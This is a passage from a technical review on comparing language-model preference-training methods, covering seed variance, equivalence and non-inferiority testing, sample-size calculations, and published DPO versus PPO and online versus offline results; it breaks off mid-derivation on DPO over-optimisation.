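Whether to count hyperparameter search in the compute budget depends on the purpose of the comparison. A team with a new model and new data should count it, because settings tuned elsewhere may work poorly. A team that retrains the same model on similar data every month can spread the search's compute over many runs. Researchers who only want to know which method can produce the better policy may leave it out, as long as they search thoroughly for both methods.

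Stopping weak runs early reduces the compute a search needs. Training 18 settings for 30% of the usual time and finishing only the best three takes the equivalent of 7.5 full runs instead of 18. Algorithms that use earlier results to choose the next setting can also help. In simulations based on their recorded runs, Mahadik and colleagues found that such algorithms usually beat random search when given enough compute for about 16 full runs, but not when given enough for only two.

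### Variation between training runs

Two training runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different models. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model eight times with a variant of DPO, changing only the seed.

In one test, the model had to sort questions about company filings into five categories. Accuracy was 93.8% before DPO and between 48.8% and 76.9% after it, depending on the seed. On another test, which involved extracting three details from a text, all eight models scored between 93.8% and 100%. A researcher who trained only once could have reported a loss of 17 points or 45 points on the first test, with no way of knowing how typical that result was.

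Adding test prompts does not reduce this variation. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of error. If each method has $n$ runs, each run has its own sample of test items, and both methods vary equally, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2(\sigma^2 + v)}{n}$$

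Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance between training runs, and $v$ is the variance from using a limited number of test items. Adding test items reduces $v$ but not $\sigma^2$. Only adding training runs reduces both parts.

Many papers calculate a confidence interval by resampling the test items while treating the trained models as fixed. Such an interval is valid for comparing those models but can be far too narrow for comparing the training methods. In simulations where runs differed strongly, Knopov and Shvai found that intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 53% of the time.

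An interval that is too narrow can also make two runs of the same method look like different methods. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares two language models that differed only in their random seed. A resampling test still found a significant difference in their loss.

Even three runs per method can be too few for any conclusion. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a small DPO experiment with three seeds, in which the differences between two conditions were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069. The paper also uses a test that calculates how often randomly flipping the signs of the three differences would give an average at least this far from zero. Three signs have only eight possible combinations, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.25. The p-value is already at that minimum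 because all three differences have the same sign, so even much larger differences would not have been significant on this test.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if two methods were equally good. Small or noisy experiments rarely produce surprising data, so a researcher who collects less evidence is more likely to find no significant difference.

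Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two ways to train a type of image model, with two runs per method. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the experiment was too small to reliably show that the true difference was below 0.01. Even if the methods were exactly equal, the variation seen in those runs meant that two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of showing this, and an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method. The figure of 12 is itself very uncertain (95% interval 4 to 3,542), because it is hard to estimate how much runs vary from only four of them.

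To show that a cheaper method is as good, the test has to start from the opposite assumption. Let $\Delta$ be the cheaper method's true score minus the expensive method's, and let $\delta$ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the team would accept. The starting assumption is that the cheaper method is unacceptably worse:

$$H_0:\ \Delta \le -\delta$$

The team can claim non-inferiority only if the data make a $\Delta$ of $-\delta$ or lower implausible. At the usual 5% level, this means the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ has to be above $-\delta$. The interval is 90% because only the lower end matters, and a 90% interval leaves 5% below it.

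A claim of equivalence must also rule out that the cheaper method is better by $\delta$ or more. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), adds a second test with the starting assumption $\Delta \ge \delta$. Both tests succeed only when the whole 90% interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A team that wants to save money needs only the non-inferiority test, since the team won't mind if the cheaper method is better.

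These examples use a margin of 2 points:

| 90% interval for cheaper minus expensive | Ordinary test | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to +1.0 | no significant difference | yes | yes |
| −6.0 to +5.0 | no significant difference | not shown | not shown |
| −1.7 to −0.3 | significantly worse | yes | yes |
| +0.5 to +3.5 | significantly better | yes | not shown |

A paper would report both of the first two experiments as "no significant difference", although only the first supports a claim of equality. In the third, the cheaper method is almost certainly worse, but by less than the team cares about.

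A small change in the margin can change the result of an equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* reports such tests for ten pairs of model designs. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who chose between these margins after seeing the results could therefore decide whether five pairs or all ten counted as equivalent.

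### How many comparisons a claim needs

Suppose a judge compares a DPO model directly with a PPO model on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, and each wins half the time. The standard error of the win rate is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/805}$, or 1.76 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. DPO's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46.5% to 53.5%.

To show that DPO loses less than 2 points, the team has to rule out a true win rate of 48% or lower. If the methods really are equal, the number of comparisons needed is

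$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95} + z_{0.80})^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.25}{0.0004} \approx 3{,}900$$

Here 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power, meaning the test would succeed in four out of five such experiments. With only 805 prompts, it would succeed about 30% of the time.

The number rises quickly as the claim becomes stricter:

| Claim to show with 80% power | True win rate | Comparisons |
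|---|---|---|
| Loses less than 5 points | 50% | 620 |
| Loses less than 2 points | 50% | 3,900 |
| Within 2 points in either direction | 50% | 5,400 |
| Loses less than 1 point | 50% | 15,500 |
| Loses less than 2 points | 49% | 15,500 |

The last row shows that approving a cheaper method that is slightly worse but still acceptable takes about four times as many comparisons as approving one that is exactly equal.

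Judge errors further increase the number of comparisons needed. If a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, a true loss of 2 points appears as 1.2 points in the votes. Ruling out a loss of that size takes about 10,700 comparisons.

Comparing each method with a fixed opponent is also less efficient, because both win rates then have sampling error. If those errors were independent, the team would need about 7,700 prompts per method for the 2-point margin. Using the same prompts for both methods usually reduces that number, because both tend to do worse on hard prompts.

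These calculations apply to one pair of trained models, so to make a claim about the methods, the team also has to repeat the training. Suppose the win rate varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, similar to the spread Yuan found on the two more stable of three tests. Even with unlimited prompts, showing that any loss is less than 2 points would take about eight runs of each method. In the earlier cost example, those runs would take 288 chip-hours and cost less than $600. A small team could afford that, but most teams could not afford the same number of runs for a very large model.

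### Several benchmarks or several methods

Researchers who make many comparisons are likely to find some differences by chance. If 20 new methods are all exactly as good as DPO and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significantly different, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 methods would be tested at the 0.25% level.

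This correction also makes real differences harder to detect. Yuan cites a study in which none of 20 DPO variants beat ordinary DPO after the correction, but that result alone doesn't show that the variants are equal to DPO.

A team that requires the cheaper method to pass a non-inferiority test on every outcome doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. If the method is unacceptably worse on even one outcome, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But a good method may fail a test by chance. With five independent outcomes and 80% power on each, a method that is equal on all of them passes all five tests only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 7,000 comparisons per outcome instead of 3,900.

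### Equivalence tests in published work

Some researchers have started to use equivalence tests for fine-tuning. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compares a cheaper form of LoRA with the full version in supervised fine-tuning, using eight seeds for each. With a margin of 2 points, five of six comparisons showed equivalence. In the sixth, the cheaper method averaged 0.3 points higher, but the runs varied so much that the confidence interval, −2.04 to 2.64, extended past the margin on both sides.

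Yuan used TOST to test whether the model after DPO was equivalent to the SFT model it started from. Yuan fixed the margin at 5 points before six of the eight runs. To pass, a task needed two intervals inside the margin, one based on the variation between runs and one based on resampling the test items. At least seven of the eight runs also had to be within 5 points of the SFT model.

The model passed the equivalence test on extracting details from a text, with an average loss of 0.55 points, but clearly failed it on sorting questions into categories, with a loss of 30 points. On the third task, writing structured commands for a software tool, it lost 3.5 points. The interval based on runs, from −4.6 to −2.5, was inside the margin, but the one based on test items reached −5.3, which was outside it. Yuan therefore did not claim equivalence on this task, although an analysis of the runs alone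 would have supported it.

Yuan knew of no earlier DPO study whose main test of the model's abilities was a preregistered equivalence test, but mentions an earlier one by Bao and Abisado that used TOST as a secondary check. No published study appears to have tested equivalence or non-inferiority between two preference-training methods, including DPO and PPO, though the literature is large and one may exist. Claims that DPO matches PPO have so far relied on small measured gaps, often from a single training run per method.

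## DPO against PPO on the same data

Published comparisons of DPO and PPO disagree. DPO did better in the 2023 paper that introduced it, PPO did better in most tests from 2024, and DPO did better again in the largest search of settings, from 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from how well each team got PPO to work and whether the team tested the offline form of DPO, which takes less compute.

### The first tests and their PPO baseline

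Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they knew the true reward. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a film review and trained it to continue in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to label one of two continuations as chosen, and later to score the trained models. Across 22 runs, with several settings for each method, they measured the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence.

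DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of through a reward model. This is odd because that PPO was optimising the RLHF objective with the true reward, and the best solution to that objective has the highest reward possible at its distance from the reference model. If DPO did better using only preference pairs, the PPO runs must have fallen short of that optimum. One of the PPO versions had normalised rewards and extra tuning, so the result is decent evidence that PPO is hard to run well, but much weaker evidence that a well-run PPO would lose to DPO.

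The second task was summarising Reddit posts, with both methods starting from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. At higher temperatures PPO's summaries got worse, eventually no better than the base model's, while DPO's held up. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

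Of the three tests, this one gives the strongest evidence for DPO, because PPO had extra unlabelled prompts to train on and Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$. In the human comparison, raters chose DPO's summary in 58% of 272 responses, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 64%.

The third task, single-turn dialogue, had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model trained with PPO on the same kind of data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a base 2.8-billion-parameter model. As a stand-in, they sampled 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this or better. They call the stand-in a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance", which is a reasonable guess, but the dialogue test doesn't show that DPO beats PPO.

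### A stronger PPO on the same dialogue data

Xu and colleagues reported that companies had used PPO to build products such as ChatGPT, yet DPO had many of the best results on academic benchmarks. They suspected that academic PPO runs were poor, and in 2024 they repeated the dialogue comparison with a version of PPO they had worked on.

The experiment used Llama 2 7B and about 170,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. A reward model that played no part in training gave average scores of 0.532 to the SFT model, 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. Iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers beat DPO's 42% of the time, lost 30% and tied 28%. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, with 36% wins, 28% losses and 36% ties.

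GPT-4 also compared each method with the chosen responses in the dataset. PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%, so comparing the methods only through a fixed opponent would have hidden most of the difference. The strength of the direct result depends on the number of prompts. With ties left out of the test, a 42% to 30% split would be significant at the 5% level with 200 prompts, but not with 100.

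*OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software package for this kind of training, compares PPO and DPO on 160 prompts, too few to show which is better. PPO beat the SFT model 63.5% of the time and DPO beat it 60.1% of the time, each with an error of about 3.8 points. PPO's answers were also 12% longer.

### Safety training, and how DPO depends on the pairs

Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap on SafeRLHF, a set of over 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. To merge the two labels, they marked the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The dataset's evaluation models then scored the trained policies. In this table, a helpfulness of zero means the policy was as helpful as the model that the dataset's creators had released.

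| Training of Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| PPO from that model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, pairs of two unsafe responses removed | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO, pairs of two safe responses removed | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
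| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Applying DPO directly to the SFT model left almost half the responses unsafe and made the model less helpful. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the SFT model, which had learned from general instructions, and the preference pairs, which contained quite different text. Extra SFT on the safe responses reduced this mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points.

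The labelling rule explains the effect of filtering fairly well. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, the rule still marks one as chosen, so DPO may make an unsafe response more likely. Removing those pairs helped on both measures. Helpfulness decides the label only when both responses are safe, so it's no surprise that a model trained without those pairs became safe and unhelpful.

In their main results table for this dataset, Xu and colleagues give DPO's safety rate as 95.8% and its helpfulness as −2.86, the same figures as for the version without safe pairs. DPO could learn to be helpful on this dataset, though that table doesn't show it. The version without doubly unsafe pairs scored 2.46 for helpfulness, above the 1.69 for PPO without extra SFT, but gave unsafe responses about a fifth of the time. The evidence still favors PPO, since no version of DPO matched it on both measures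 at once, and PPO needed no filtering. A team that wants to use DPO can probably change the outcome more with an afternoon's work on the pairs than with any change to the loss.

### Programming problems with a near-perfect reward

The two methods differ most on code. APPS is a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, and each problem has test cases that a program must pass. Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 10 for a program that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. APPS has no preference pairs, so they made pairs for iterative DPO by sampling five programs per problem and sorting them with the same tests. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

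The table gives the share of introductory problems that a model solved with at least one of five attempts:

| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO made the model worse at every size. PPO improved the two larger models but slightly hurt the smallest, which had 7 billion parameters, so stopping after SFT worked best for that model on this task.

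CodeContests is harder. A model writes 1,000 programs per problem and may submit ten of those that pass a few public tests. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised that to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

The model could solve 15% of the problems before DPO training and scored zero afterward. The training run broke the model, so the score doesn't measure how far DPO lags behind PPO when it works. One possible cause is that the DPO loss can improve even when the chosen response loses probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Correct and incorrect programs for the same problem share many lines, so making the incorrect program less likely can easily make the correct one less likely too.

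These experiments also leave out the learned reward model, the part of RLHF that most often goes wrong. PPO received true test results instead, so it had no reward model errors to exploit. Code therefore fits the prediction by Swamy and colleagues that PPO's advantage should be largest where a good answer is hard to write and easy to check. But because a program did the checking, the results provide little evidence about whether a reward model fitted to 60,000 preference pairs would check answers as well.

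### How much PPO depends on its settings

Xu and colleagues then tested what made their PPO work. They started with a basic version that used batches of 64 and added three changes, one after another.

The first change, advantage normalisation, rescaled the advantages in each batch to the same average and spread. The advantage, which PPO learns from, is how much better or worse a response did than the value model predicted. The second change was a much larger batch. The third replaced the fixed reference model with a slowly updated average of recent versions of the policy.

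| | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

On the introductory problems, basic PPO scored 18.0%, less than half the SFT model's score, while iterative DPO scored 34.2%. The finished version of PPO beat iterative DPO with the same model, problems and reward, so a researcher who had tested only basic PPO would have wrongly concluded that the cheaper method was far better.

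PPO's settings mattered much less on dialogue. Basic PPO scored 0.706, already above the 0.678 for iterative DPO, and all three changes together added only 0.012. So poor PPO settings can explain why PPO loses to DPO on some tasks, but they may not explain every result that favours DPO.

The moving reference model also complicates the comparison. It weakens the constraint that keeps PPO close to the SFT model, while ordinary DPO retains that constraint. Part of the last improvement, from 42.3% to 44.4%, may simply come from letting PPO move further from the SFT model.

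### Five datasets, and one that decides the safety result

Ivison and colleagues came closer to changing only the algorithm. PPO led DPO by an average of 0.7 points across their five datasets. Its average lead in safety came from the Chatbot Arena votes, where it was 12.1 points ahead, while on the other four datasets it was behind by an average of about 0.2 points.

That one result also accounts for much of PPO's overall lead. The 0.7-point lead is an average over six categories and five datasets, so a 12.1-point difference in one category on one dataset contributes about 0.4 points. Without it, PPO's lead would be about 0.3 points.

 

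That cell still matters, though. Training on these votes made the model less safe with both methods, but PPO did less damage. A team can't always tell in advance that its labels reward unsafe answers, so a method that limits the harm from bad labels is useful. Alternatively, the PPO model may simply have learned less from the votes, which a comparison at equal KL divergence could reveal.

*RLHF roundup*, an Interconnects newsletter post by a member of the team, reports that, in a series of improvements, replacing DPO with PPO on the same data added 1.2 points. The team then tried a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which raised only some scores, and extra reasoning prompts, which gave no reliable gain. The post also describes the PPO models as "extremely yappy", despite their high length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.

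### The choice of data against the choice of algorithm

When Ivison and colleagues kept DPO fixed and changed the dataset, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. That 9.5-point range is more than thirteen times the average gap between DPO and PPO. The best data were synthetic, with separate ratings for different aspects of each response.

That ratio somewhat overstates the effect of the data, because it compares the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets with the average difference between two methods. If the 14 scores roughly followed a bell curve, two datasets picked at random would differ by about 3 points, which is still four times the gap between PPO and DPO.

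Newer models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO on each of five public datasets, keeping all other training settings constant. Averaged over 14 tests, the Llama model scored 50.1 before DPO and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on the dataset. The smallest gain was less than 0.1 points before rounding. The Qwen model went from 56.6 to between 57.0 and 59.6.

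As with the two algorithms, the gains and losses on individual tests were larger than the changes in the averages. DPO on a dataset of only programming pairs raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, its best on that test. But its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 55.0% to 45.1%.

Some of this spread may come from differences in dataset size and from using the same training settings throughout, rather than from the quality of the preferences. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate for one dataset could be among the worst for another, so shared settings can favor some datasets. Djuhera and colleagues also found a possible fault in the labels. In four of the five datasets, a separate reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the recorded choices. They used reward-model scores and ratings of the prompts to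 select a mixture from all five datasets. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and did better on key benchmarks.

None of these runs used PPO, so they don't measure the gap between the two algorithms on the same models. On these figures, though, a team with little money would probably gain more from trying DPO on a second public dataset than from switching to PPO, unless the first dataset was already good. In the earlier cost example, running DPO on both datasets takes as many chip-hours as one PPO run. A team that has found good data can still test whether PPO adds another point or so.

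### Larger models and simpler online methods

Nvidia ran two comparisons in 2024 with 70-billion-parameter models, much larger than those in the other studies. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes the first, in which PPO and DPO started from the same SFT model and used about 7,200 preference pairs. PPO scored higher on MT-Bench (8.13 to 8.04) and AlpacaEval 2 (33.2% to 30.7%), while DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (41.8 to 39.9). All three differences are small compared with the error of the tests.

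TruthfulQA is the exception: DPO raised the score from 60.3% to 63.2%, while PPO lowered it to 56.3%. *HelpSteer2* suggests that PPO's prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, so the policy drifted and became worse at them. Ivison and colleagues also found PPO behind in truthfulness, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On the other three tests, PPO scored close to the SFT model, so its near-ties with DPO partly reflect how little either method changed the scores.

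The second comparison, in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model that had already gone through preference training. In addition to DPO and PPO, it tested REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Like GRPO, the version used here has no value model. It samples four responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three.

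| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO, weighted by strength of preference | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0 | 2,200 |

PPO scores 2.8 points higher than the better of these two DPO versions on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 1.7, and ties with it on MT-Bench. PPO's clearest lead is 5.7 points on Arena-Hard, though even there the confidence intervals overlap slightly. REINFORCE beats PPO by a much larger margin than PPO beats DPO.

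Longer answers explain some of this. REINFORCE's answers were almost 50% longer than DPO's, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* labels only the AlpacaEval scores as corrected for length. When Li and colleagues asked a model of the same size for more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose by 9 points. REINFORCE leads PPO by 26 points on Arena-Hard, so length is unlikely to account for the whole gap, and it still leads by 14 points on AlpacaEval after the length correction.

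The data weren't quite equal either. DPO trained only on the preference pairs, while PPO and REINFORCE used a reward model trained first on separate human ratings of helpfulness, from 0 to 4, and then on the pairs. This is a sensible way to build a reward model, but the gap then reflects the extra ratings as well as the algorithm.

REINFORCE needs less memory than PPO but no less computation. In the earlier compute example, with four responses sampled per prompt and the reward model's training included, it would take nearly four times as many operations as DPO. A team that compares DPO only with PPO could miss that another online method is worth the extra computation.

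### A large search in which DPO beat PPO

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tried to give seventeen algorithms an equal chance, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and over 3,500 training runs. After talking to the methods' developers, they chose three hyperparameters for each algorithm and tried three values of each. They then used two Gemma judges of different sizes to measure how often each algorithm's best version beat the SFT model on 200 prompts.

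| Win rate against the SFT model | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |

DPO leads PPO by 8 to 11 points in all four columns. With 200 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is nearly 5 points, so a single column would be weak evidence. The agreement across columns is stronger evidence, but weaker than four separate experiments would provide, because both judges scored the same trained models.

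Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is 70% accurate. If its errors were random, even a model that gave the better answer to every prompt would win only about 70% of the time, yet GRPO won 75%. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 200 prompts, or the judge's errors could favour the kind of answer that training against a related reward model produces.

The main limitation for anyone hoping to save compute is that this DPO was online. It collected new preferences during training, which by the earlier count of operations takes about as much compute as PPO. The result supports the DPO loss but doesn't show how the offline version would perform.

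The search may also have tuned the wrong settings for PPO, despite the equal budget. It covered the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and the sampling temperature, but not batch size or advantage normalisation, which made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' code experiments. However, Xu and colleagues' basic PPO did well on dialogue without either change, so this can't fully explain why the two teams reached opposite results on similar data. Their models also differed in size, and Spangher and colleagues say that training with a reward model gets harder when both it and the policy are small. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) points out that Spangher and colleagues tested only one size, so they could not have seen a ranking change as models grow.

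In both this study and Nvidia's, a simple online method without a value model beat PPO, at 2 billion parameters and at 70 billion. So PPO's results against DPO are probably a poor measure of how well online training can do at its best.

### What developers' choices can show

Developers' choices are weaker evidence than any of these experiments, because a company may choose a method for its cost or because its engineers already have the software. Xu and colleagues remark that PPO lay behind the most successful products, but this describes what companies did by 2024, without a DPO-trained version of the same product to compare. The Olmo 3 recipe doesn't allow the comparison either, because it uses DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. Outsiders can rarely run the comparison themselves because, as Djuhera and colleagues note, most developers of leading models don't release their preference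 pairs.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later Nvidia report, uses REINFORCE with the leave-one-out average, and justifies the choice by citing earlier work in which that method did much better than PPO and DPO with similar reward models and data. It doesn't repeat the comparison, so it adds no new evidence about the algorithms and doesn't count as a second result in favour of online training.

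The report does test the effect of changing the reward model. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard before this training. With the algorithm and the starting model held fixed, its score rose to 69.8 with a reward model trained on multilingual preferences, 80.7 with an older reward model, and 87.0 with one trained on new English preferences. Each run also used the prompts from its own reward model's training set, so the 17-point gap between the best and worst runs comes from the prompts and the preference data together. That gap is about three times PPO's lead over DPO on the same benchmark in Nvidia's 2024 comparison.

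## Offline training against training on fresh samples

PPO's lead over ordinary DPO in most of the 2024 comparisons could come from its loss or from the fresh responses it trains on. A team that wants the better model has to run PPO if the lead comes from the loss, but if it comes from the fresh responses, the team can keep the DPO loss and train on responses sampled from its current policy.

### Comparing models at equal KL divergence

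Two training runs rarely move the policy equally far from the reference model. One may have a higher learning rate or more updates, and a comparison of the finished models then mixes up the method with the distance. Researchers therefore often plot quality against the KL divergence, which is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

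averaged over prompts. If a policy's 100-token responses have a KL of 10, each token is typically about 10% more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

A small KL is desirable because it suggests that the policy has kept most of the reference model's abilities, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They also show that sampling four responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward produces a KL of at most $\log 4 - 3/4$, or 0.64. By that same reward, the kept response beats a single fresh sample at most 80% of the time. With 16 responses, the limits are 1.84 and 94%. By comparison, a trained policy that needs a KL of 20 to beat its reference model 80% of the time has moved far from that model relative to its gain.

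These invented win rates against a fixed opponent show how to read such a curve:

| KL divergence | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 45% |
| 15 | 46% | 56% |
| 40 | 38% | 60% |
| 80 | 30% | 52% |

The scores in both columns rise and then fall, which is over-optimisation. At a KL of 15, the online method leads by 10 points. The two methods' best checkpoints differ by 14 points and their last checkpoints by 22. Comparing the best offline checkpoint with an early online one would show a tie.

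Two policies with equal KL from the starting model can differ in how much they cost to train and how much their other abilities were damaged. Opening every answer with the same greeting, for example, increases a policy's KL without making it better or worse at anything that matters.

### One loss, four datasets

Tang and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with a loss called IPO, which works both offline and online. They avoided PPO because its loss is designed for fresh samples, so there is no obvious way to run it offline. The IPO loss is $(\beta\rho - \tfrac12)^2$, where $\rho$ is the chosen response's log-ratio (policy over reference) minus the rejected response's. Unlike DPO's loss, it reaches its minimum at a finite $\rho$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$.

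An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the preference pairs. The 770-million-parameter offline policy trained directly on those pairs. For the online policy, a preference model of the same size trained on the pairs and then labelled responses the policy generated during training. Then the gold model compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent.

On all four datasets (Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena votes, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data), both methods improved and then got worse as the KL grew. The online policy generally performed better at equal KL. Its peak was higher on every dataset, by a larger margin on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two.

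The tuning mostly favoured the offline method. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with different learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, but used one group of settings for the online runs. However, earlier work had tuned those online settings extensively on the summarisation task.

The gold model may have favoured the online policy. The gold model belonged to the same T5 family as the preference model that guided online training, so the two may have shared errors. All the prompts also came from the training data. The models are small and old, so the experiment is better evidence about the cause of the gap than about its size today.

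### What explains the gap

Online training might do better simply because it covers more kinds of response. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. When the pairs were shuffled, the offline policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online policy.

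The shuffled run used the same responses with the same labels, so with this loss, coverage alone can't explain the gap. Shuffling removed the match between each response and the policy at the moment of the update. But a small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date, which makes cheaper versions of online training possible.

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse because its pairs contained poor responses. They replaced those pairs with ones generated by the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate. The offline policy trained on the new pairs barely improved on the SFT model.

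Another dataset paired responses from the SFT model with responses from an online policy after 800 updates, and it worked about as well as the original data. Pairs from online policies at 800 and 4,000 updates did not work as well, even though they were of higher quality. A team preparing data for offline training should therefore probably sample from its own starting model before it pays for responses from a stronger one.

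A policy trained with DPO or IPO also works as a classifier, because its probabilities imply which response in a pair is better. The offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Even among the offline runs, classification accuracy hardly correlated with win rate, so it is a poor basis for choosing between training runs.

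DPO and IPO both contrast two responses. Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair. With this loss, online training still did better on two of three datasets, but offline training did as well or slightly better on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on the shuffled online data gave almost the same curve as online training. Coverage therefore seems to explain much of the gap when the loss only imitates the better response, but much less of it when the loss contrasts two responses.

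Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters reached higher peak performance than the smallest policy, and the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as size increased. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the gap would close in a larger model.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO over-optimises even though it has no reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested three offline losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. According to the summary in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), quality fell with all three once the KL passed a certain point. The decline was often clearer in smaller models, and a length penalty didn't prevent it.

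Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to DPO's built-in restraint. With $\rho$ as before, the DPO loss near the start of training is approximately

$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\rho \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\rho^2$$

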